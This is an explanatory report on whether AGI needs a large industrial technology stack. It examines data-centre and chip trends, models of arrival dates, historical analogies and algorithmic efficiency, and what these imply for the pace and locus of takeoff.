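# Whether AGI needs a technology stack first, and what that means for the pace and place of takeoff

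## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. It would run on chips and electricity in data centres, using software, training data and training methods that somebody had to produce first. These inputs form a technology stack, in which each layer depends on others. How AGI arrives, and how much warning the world gets, may depend on how large the stack has to be and how long it takes to build.

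On one view, AGI first requires a large technology stack, much of it physical, costly and slow to build. AGI would therefore come at the end of a long industrial build-up, not overnight from a single invention. The view has no founding text, though several authors have argued for parts of it.

People draw three conclusions from this claim. The first is that AGI cannot appear before the slowest layer of the stack is ready. The second is that its approach will be visible, because chip factories and data centres that use as much power as a city are hard to hide. The third is that its growth after arrival will still depend on factories and power, since running more copies of an AI takes more chips. The first conclusion is close to true by definition. The other two depend on which input arrives last. A power station is visible while it is being built, but a new training method may exist for months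 before anyone outside one laboratory hears of it.

### The layers, from lithography to training methods

The stack begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin silicon discs that factories cut into chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML shipped its first pre-production model in 2010, but chipmakers did not reach volume production with the technology until around 2019.

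Chip factories put each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and Samsung and Intel compete with it. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI processors need very fast memory beside them, and the factories where SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it also take years to build.

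Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. Nvidia has shipped a new generation about every two years. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an analysis on a German stock-market site, reports that Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, $60.1 billion of it from the large cloud companies.

The chips go into data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. One example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the site had no computing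 capacity in February 2025. By October its capacity equalled that of 280,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and by April 2026 it had doubled. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle own many of the other large sites. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

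Power comes from utilities or from on-site gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large turbines. A new grid connection or power station can take longer to build than the data centre that needs it, which is one reason some developers generate their own electricity.

The remaining layers, software tools and training data, are not physical. The tools translate a researcher's instructions into work for thousands of chips at once. The main ones are Nvidia's CUDA, Google's JAX, and PyTorch, an open-source tool that began at Meta. They took many years to mature, but copying them costs almost nothing. Training data include web pages, books, program code, examples written by paid specialists, and practice tasks that software can mark. People took decades to write the web pages, whereas a laboratory can produce new practice tasks in weeks.

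Training methods are the procedures that turn data and computing into a capable model. Company laboratories and universities develop them, and their build time is the hardest to state. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but most of the efficiency gain since then has come from many small changes, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

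### Training, running and the FLOP

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well on the training data. Running the finished model, called inference, means using those numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A company pays for training before it has a product, and for inference every time somebody uses the product. The same chips can often do both. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and half to run models for customers. In 2024, most of the computing for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs.

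The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Companies rarely publish such numbers, so larger runs have very probably taken place since. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. At 40 per cent of that peak, 1.5 million H100s would perform Grok 4's total in about ten days.

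### The size of the stack in late 2026

That number of chips is no longer hypothetical. The spending figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's quarterly tally of company accounts. The other figures come from Epoch AI's dashboard and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centre by computing capacity | Colossus 2, equal to 1.5 million H100 chips | Epoch AI |
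| Largest data centre by electrical power | Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, about 1,037 megawatts | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Compute for training frontier language models | grows 5 times a year since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | grows 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI |
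| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | grows 1.49 times a year since 2023 | Epoch AI |

Colossus 2 is second by power, at about 946 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. The gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, since Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and Meta's Hyperion should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

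The spending total has more than tripled in two years. Quartz (2026) reported that the same four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. The total is an imperfect measure of spending on the AI stack. Amazon's share includes its retail business, and only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud division. The total also omits other large builders, such as SpaceX. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news item that draws on the Financial Times, puts SpaceX's planned spending for 2026 at $88.1 billion.

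Both money and supply are limits. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

The growth rates in the table are hard to reconcile over the long run, because training compute grows fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows only two and a half times. Longer training runs make up part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but argues that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. The leading laboratories have also increased their share of the world's AI chips. Once that share is high, Epoch AI expects the laboratories'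 growth to depend more directly on total chip production. These trends are perhaps the best numerical support for the third conclusion, that AI's growth will stay tied to factories, although they concern only physical computing.

The evidence on visibility is more mixed. Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images and building permits, and says their true capacity and progress were previously opaque. By September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether the chips inside are training one large model or serving many customers.

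### Effective compute

Counting chips also misses improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a laboratory that adopts it gains about as much as it would from tripling its hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year, computing per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware rises by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. Multiplying 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They call the estimate conservative, but each factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply.

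Some of this would continue even if spending stopped growing. By their figures, better chips and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This fall in cost doesn't show how much more able the best systems would become, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability rises in proportion to effective compute or far more slowly.

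Effective compute can rise without any change in the factories. Forethought, a research organisation, describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. This matters for the claim about the stack because, if such progress can go far enough on existing machines, the physical layers no longer determine the pace of takeoff.

### Takeoff, its pace and its locus

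Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence, the far end of that period, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Pace means how long takeoff lasts and whether it contains sudden jumps. Older writing often uses "hard" for a fast takeoff and "soft" for a gradual one. According to the wiki entry *AI Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that large resource overhangs make a hard takeoff more likely. There is a hardware overhang, for example, if more computing equipment than an AI needs already exists when the method for building that AI is found.

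Locus means where takeoff happens and who controls it: one project, one country, or an economy spread over many. Pace and locus are separate questions, though authors often answer them together. The forum essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a "sharp localized takeoff", meaning a fast pace and a narrow locus. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. An AI built around that core would need far less computing power than today's models, so it would not need most of the stack in the table above.

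Another forum essay is *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The essay suggests that current methods may yield AGI very soon, but that takeoff could plausibly wait until 2040–2050, with nothing substantially new until an industrial explosion that the AGIs set off speeds them up. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or something as radical within a year or two. Epoch AI quotes her to question the step from automating AI research to building things in the physical world.

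### Two early sources

*The AGI Tech Stack* (Joseph, 2022), a set of slides for a talk at the Third Neural Scaling Laws Workshop, is an early explicit statement of the stack view. In it, the AI researcher Sonia Joseph describes AGI as "a supply chain interfacing with capitalism" rather than a single agent or a single inflection point. She expects AGI to become entwined with existing incentives, and remarks that Wall Street is already a superintelligence. She adds, "This is the slow take-off timeline."

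In the slides, Joseph asserts the link between supply chain and slow takeoff without arguing for it. He also goes beyond the claim that AGI needs a stack and identifies AGI with the supply chain itself. Gradual arrival then follows almost by definition, whereas if AGI is the product of a supply chain, it could still appear all at once after the chain had grown slowly for decades. Much of the rest of the talk covers where in the stack to found a company and how to organise an ambitious AGI project, with OpenAI and DeepMind as examples.

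A year earlier, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, in *Poll*, which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. Their own examples included takeoff speed and the number of organisations in control. None of the 28 answers includes the claim that AGI must wait for a technology stack, but three come close to it.

One respondent asks how far data, compute, insight or something else holds AGI back, and whether ten times the compute could replace one massive insight. This respondent thinks the answer would affect when AGI arrives and whether a small or a large firm builds it. Another asks whether developers can reach AGI without running into constraints or will need radically new concepts and tools. If AGI needs another breakthrough, today's machine learning will by then be a standard component that anyone can buy, and the companies that sell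 it will greatly influence what others build on it.

According to the third answer, an AGI that ran well only on an exotic, specialised processor would be easier for governments to control, at least for the couple of years until others stole or reinvented the design. One reply is an offer to bet that custom chips would give the decisive system less than a tenfold speed-up over the hardware at other major AI companies.

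## What it means for AGI to require a technology stack

The claim that AGI requires a technology stack can be read in at least three ways. The weakest reading is that AGI needs some stack, which is true of any machine and so doesn't help forecast when AGI will arrive.

The small-stack reading is that AGI needs only a modest amount of chips, software and data, perhaps less than companies already own. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, takes roughly this view in *Foom & Doom 1*. The industrial reading is that AGI needs a stack so large that only a mature industry can supply it, with advanced chip factories, gigawatts of electricity and many years of accumulated engineering.

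Only the industrial reading supports forecasts of a late, visible and gradual arrival. If a small stack is enough and already exists, the missing piece is an idea, which could come at any time and without outward signs. Whoever has the idea could also run many copies of the resulting AGI at once on machines that companies have built for other purposes.

Even the industrial reading helps with forecasting only if the stack is still unfinished. If AGI needs a data centre the size of Colossus 2, which is enormous by historical standards, that would explain why AGI did not arrive in 1995. But Colossus 2 is already running, so the requirement would help a forecaster in 2026 no more than if a small stack were enough.

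### The argument from an industrial stack

Written out in full, the argument has five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. *AGI needs more computing, power or data than anyone can yet assemble.* The human brain is the usual counterexample, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from far fewer words than a language model does. It proves that a cheap method exists in nature, though not that engineers will find it soon.
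2. *Nothing else can make up for the missing input.* Better algorithms already make up for missing chips every year, and the premise holds only if such savings run out before AGI.
3. *The missing input is physical and takes years to build.* It could instead be a training method, which a small team might find next month or not for decades.
4. *Outsiders can judge from the construction how near AGI is.* They can count chips and megawatts, but nobody knows how many AGI needs, so the count does not show how far there is to go.
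5. *After AGI arrives, it can improve only as fast as industry adds more of the same input.* AGI systems might instead find better algorithms and run them on existing chips. Growth could then be very fast until those savings ran out.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, someone who expects AGI to need far larger data centres can still expect its arrival to be a surprise, because nobody knows how much larger they need to be. The premise that nothing can replace the missing input seems the most doubtful of the five, and the arrival date depends heavily on it.

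### Two models of the arrival date

In the strict model, AGI needs a minimum amount of each input, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. AGI arrives when the last input does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_algorithms, T_data)

T is the arrival date, each term in the brackets is the date when that input reaches its minimum, and "max" means the latest of those dates. The last input to reach its minimum is the binding constraint, because more of the others would not bring AGI any sooner.

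In the substitution model, AGI arrives when effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, reaches a single threshold. A laboratory can make up for poor algorithms by buying more chips, or for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If AGI needs a millionfold increase in effective compute, it arrives after log(1,000,000) ÷ log(12), or about 5.6 years. By then compute has grown about 2,200-fold and efficiency about 450-fold.

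Now suppose that AGI has two separate requirements: compute must grow 10,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency 100-fold. These increases still multiply to a million. Efficiency reaches the required level in about 4.2 years, but compute takes about 6.6, so the hardware delays AGI. By then, algorithms are about 15 times more efficient than they need to be, but the extra efficiency doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner.

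| Change to the example | Substitution model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |
| A breakthrough makes algorithms 100 times more efficient at the start | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute grows only 2 times a year | 7.7 years | 13.3 years |

With the original numbers, the models' dates for AGI differ by only a year, but they differ far more when conditions change. A breakthrough in algorithms brings AGI almost two years closer in the substitution model and makes no difference in the strict one. A shortage of chips delays AGI by about two years in the substitution model and almost seven in the strict one.

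Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the strict model to a different technology, whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in detail and running it as software. He assumed emulation becomes possible once there is enough affordable computing power, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He drew a date for each at random from a range he thought plausible, took the latest of the three, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the model, emulation has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2064, if it ever arrives.

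Hardware came last in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Sandberg thinks the order affects how much warning the world gets. If hardware comes last, there is plenty, because researchers can emulate small animals well before they can afford to emulate a person. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. Computers might by then be so cheap that, in the more extreme scenarios, a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations, compared with one at most when hardware comes last.

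These percentages are sensitive to the input data. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of scenarios and hardware in 32 per cent. The main complaint on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, is that the cost of computing in the model falls to a permanent floor fairly soon. Sandberg also tries a curve without a floor in his revised version. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the model is more useful for its structure than for its dates.

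Part of that structure mixes the two models. In Sandberg's model, the hardware date is when the project's budget can buy the required computing power. A larger budget can therefore make up for more expensive chips, but neither money nor cheaper chips can make up for missing neuroscience. AGI may well be similar, with chips and algorithms able to replace each other over a wide range while some other input has a fixed minimum.

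### Babbage, the Wright brothers and an early transformer

Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, in 1834. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards and kept its numbers in a separate store. Nobody built it, and general-purpose computers did not appear until the 1940s, about a century after he designed one.

Babbage lacked money and an industry that could make thousands of precise, identical parts at a reasonable price. The British government had spent about £17,000 on an earlier engine before giving up in 1842. In 1991, the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of a simpler Babbage design, Difference Engine No. 2, to tolerances that Victorian workshops could have achieved, and it worked, so a lack of engineering skill was not the whole reason.

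This case fits the industrial reading fairly well, because a small stack was enough for a prototype but not for a useful computing industry. Speed was a further obstacle, since a machine that can run any program in principle may still be too slow to be useful for AI. At a generous one operation a second, an Analytical Engine would need about 16 billion billion years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4.

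Powered flight has a clearer measure of hardware progress, the power-to-weight ratio of engines. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imaginary forecaster called Shorty, who reasons that human flight should become possible once engines have a higher ratio than bird muscles. Shorty likewise reasons that once developers can train a neural network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AGI should be possible in principle, and working out the details should take only a few more years.

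The engines of 1903 support only part of this reasoning. The Wright brothers calculated that they needed an engine that produced at least 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds (Simanaitis Says, *The Wright 1903 Engine Part 1*, 2018), or at most 25 pounds per horsepower. The engine they built produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds (*1903 Engine*, a page on a website about the brothers), or 15 pounds per horsepower.

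The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley had a much better engine, which weighed only 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. His aircraft still failed on its last attempt on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces a text from the National Air and Space Museum, attributes the failure to Langley simply enlarging a successful small model. The model's aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit an aircraft large enough to carry a person.

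Langley therefore had an engine about ten times better than the Wrights' minimum and still could not fly. As the strict model predicts, surplus power could not replace control of the aircraft. But the substitution model also describes part of what happened. The Wrights reduced the power they needed by testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designing efficient propellers, which let them fly with a mediocre engine.

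The case counts against the premise that outsiders can see the final step coming. The key input, light petrol engines, came from a growing car industry that anyone could observe. But two bicycle makers with a small private budget took the final step almost unnoticed, by combining such an engine with their own research on control. Many people doubted their success until they flew in public in 1908.

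The third test is a thought experiment in which researchers in 1995 receive *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer. The smaller translation model in that paper took about 3.3×10^18 FLOP to train. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, the fastest supercomputer of 1995, ran at about 170 billion operations a second on a standard test, so it would have needed more than seven months to train that model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, which would have kept the same supercomputer running for nearly 60,000 years.

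Researchers in 1995 could thus have trained a small translator at great expense, but nothing like a modern chatbot. They also had far less digital text and none of today's software for spreading work across thousands of chips. In the strict model, the early paper makes no difference while hardware is the binding constraint. In the substitution model, its value depends on how much compute it saves. A tenfold saving brings later systems forward by about five years if compute grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, but by less than two years if it grows by a factor of 4.

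Both calculations leave out how people would have reacted. A good translation program in 1996 might have persuaded companies to buy far larger computers, and then the hardware would also have arrived earlier. But the transformer seems to have less of an advantage over older designs at small scale, so its first users might have seen little reason to invest.

### How soon inventions follow their prerequisites

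The strict model forecasts well only if people make each invention soon after it becomes possible. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and took this as a sign that such inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this idea to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and argue that people discover the tree rather than design it. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs completely, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that automation is inevitable.

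One of their examples is the process for smelting aluminium with electricity, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886. Another is the telephone. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and single discoveries were the exceptions that needed explaining.

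Their example from AI is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This two-year gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model depends on the training method, and methods improved between 2020 and 2022. Part of the gap may be the time researchers took to reduce the compute needed.

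Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out cases in which the prerequisites existed but nobody took the next step for a long time, so a forecaster who counts only the inventions that came quickly will underestimate such delays. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there, partly because Chinese needs thousands of characters. The telephone case also shows that a small lead can decide who controls a new technology, since Bell received the patent although Gray was only hours behind.

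The economist W. Brian Arthur explains how the dependencies arise in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argues that every technology combines earlier technologies, that its parts are themselves technologies, and that each one uses some natural effect. A jet engine contains a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, which in turn contain blades, bearings and special alloys. Once the engine exists, it can become part of another technology.

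Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested this idea in 2006 with a simulation that began with one simple logic gate and combined parts at random. It produced complicated circuits, including one that adds eight-bit numbers, when simpler circuits had uses of their own, but not when Arthur and Polak removed those uses.

Applied to AI, Arthur's account supports the view that a stack builds up in steps, each of which has to be valuable to someone. For example, video games paid for the development of graphics chips long before AI companies wanted them. But the account gives little indication of how large the last step is. A new combination of existing parts can be cheap, as the Wrights' aircraft was, and can appear suddenly.

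AGI may not need a new combination at all. Wardley mapping, a planning method devised by the business strategist Simon Wardley, places each component of a business on a path from a new idea, through custom-built versions and finished products, to a standard commodity. AGI could just as well arise later on this path, as an existing technology becomes cheaper, more reliable or larger, although people often imagine it at the start, as the immediate result of a new idea. One forum commenter compares this with vehicles first becoming faster than horses, which might have happened between one model of car and the next, without any fundamentally new technology.

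This possibility favours the industrial reading, because repeated refinement usually takes factories, customers and money. But it does not guarantee much warning. If AGI is only one product generation better than its predecessor, outsiders may see the product line clearly and still fail to predict which generation will be AGI.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AGI rest more on beliefs about technological change in general than on facts about AI. One of their examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects each technology to level off but the next to build on it, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. A sceptic can look at the same history and expect the levelling off to last. The historical cases above fit Fisher and Severini's argument, since each supports more than one reading. But evidence as well as outlook can inform the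 choice between the two date models, because researchers can measure how much compute a new algorithm saves, and at what scale.

### A forecast that multiplies ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes an unusually explicit forecast based on the steps required for transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, while Sanders was working at OpenAI. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a higher bar than this report's definition of AGI because it includes physical work and limits the cost.

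"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Required step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
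| A massive increase in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1 per cent, and allowing for the five possible derailments reduces that to 0.4 per cent. The forecast is a version of the strict model with probabilities in place of dates, and it relies on the industrial reading. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors from expensive chip factories.

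They acknowledge that almost any list of ten uncertain steps gives a low probability, but say they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI. They also say that their probabilities allow for links between the steps. For example, they assume that in a world on its way to transformative AGI, companies would build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do today.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid arithmetic, so correlation between the steps does not by itself refute the forecast. But it is hard to estimate each probability while really imagining that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The war estimate shows how easily this goes wrong. Much of the estimated risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. But if the world has already increased chip production massively, it probably depends less on Taiwan.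 When a critic made this point online, one of the two authors replied that their estimate was perhaps based too closely on the present distribution of factories.

Such mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose the five technical probabilities had been estimated separately, and a single trend in AI progress drove all five steps. In the extreme case, the other four steps would succeed whenever the hardest one did, and the joint probability would be 16 per cent rather than 1.1 per cent. With a shared trend, the true figure would lie between the two, but the list of steps is not enough to determine where.

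Alternative routes are a more serious problem for the forecast. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for more chips, and a very capable AI could do useful work with poor robots. In a fixed list of steps, a shortfall in one area tends to count as a failure even when success in another would make up for it. AI that automates research could also improve several inputs at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider a wide range of computing requirements, so they partly account for substitution.

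The critic who raised the point about Taiwan also noted that the list includes five events that could make transformative AGI by 2043 less likely, but none that could make it more likely. He added three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment. Giving each a 5 per cent chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 raised the total probability from 0.4 to about 14 per cent, and giving each a 1 per cent chance raised it to about 3 per cent. His percentages are as speculative as the original ones, but they show that the headline figure depends heavily on which events the list leaves out.

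The estimate also depends on how AGI is defined. AI that does cognitive work at any price does not strictly need the steps on robots, running costs and mass production. Removing those three from the multiplication and leaving the other seven unchanged gives about 9 per cent. This adjustment is rough, because each probability assumes the steps before it, but it shows that 0.4 per cent is a poor guide to when AGI in the less demanding sense will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to exist for some time before it becomes transformative.

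The forecast still has 17 years to run, but two of its steps already look more likely than they did in 2023. One is a massive increase in chips and power, for which there is evidence in the largest technology companies' capital spending, which has tripled since 2024. The other is lower running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that hardware and software together had to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement takes a little over eight years, so if it began in mid-2023, it would finish around the end of 2031. The rate may not last, 100,000-fold may not be enough, and cheaper computing does not produce good robots or prevent wars.

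## Whether better algorithms can arrive before bigger hardware

The strict and substitution models treat chips and algorithms as separate inputs, each growing at its own rate. But a better algorithm can depend on hardware. It may bring little benefit until it runs on a large machine, or researchers may need large experiments to find it and confirm that it works.

A laboratory short of chips gains little from reading about an algorithm that helps only at large scale. But if an algorithm takes large experiments to discover and then works at any scale, the laboratory can use it without running those experiments, once somebody publishes or leaks it.

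### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers usually measure an algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold each year. A single figure like this is accurate only if the gain is the same for small and large models.

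Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They treat the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, f(C), so that if the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). Everyone benefits equally if f is constant, but those with larger machines benefit more if f rises with C.

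The team, most of them at MIT, first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes gave a less than twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or models that use only part of themselves for each word. Including published estimates for these brings the total gain to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

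They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. About 1.9 points of loss are unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. For the rest, the excess loss, they fitted two curves:

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at an excess loss of 2.5. A transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the later refinements helped by a similar factor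 at every size tested.

Another change that matters more at scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the model and the data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Kaplan's advice wasted almost no compute at the scales his team had tested but a lot at the larger scales used later. They did not test this experimentally, and their calculation assumes that developers had followed the advice.

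Extending the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a gain of 352 for the switch to the transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else. The product is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. On that measure, the transformer and Chinchilla changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total. The factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, from many small improvements outside the study, or from errors in either number.

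Such errors could be large. No model in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since few people have studied how to tune large ones. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD, an older optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until one team found settings that made it perform almost as well. The direction of the result therefore seems much more certain than its size.

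The apparent speed of progress also depends on the choice of comparison. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers of the mixture-of-experts type, which use only part of the model for each word. The developer invents nothing new and only buys more chips, so its efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, but its gain over an LSTM still grows by about 63 per cent a year.

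Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They estimated gains for seven advances from published results and tested five of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
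|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
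| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values stable) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (reorganises work to suit the chip's memory) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

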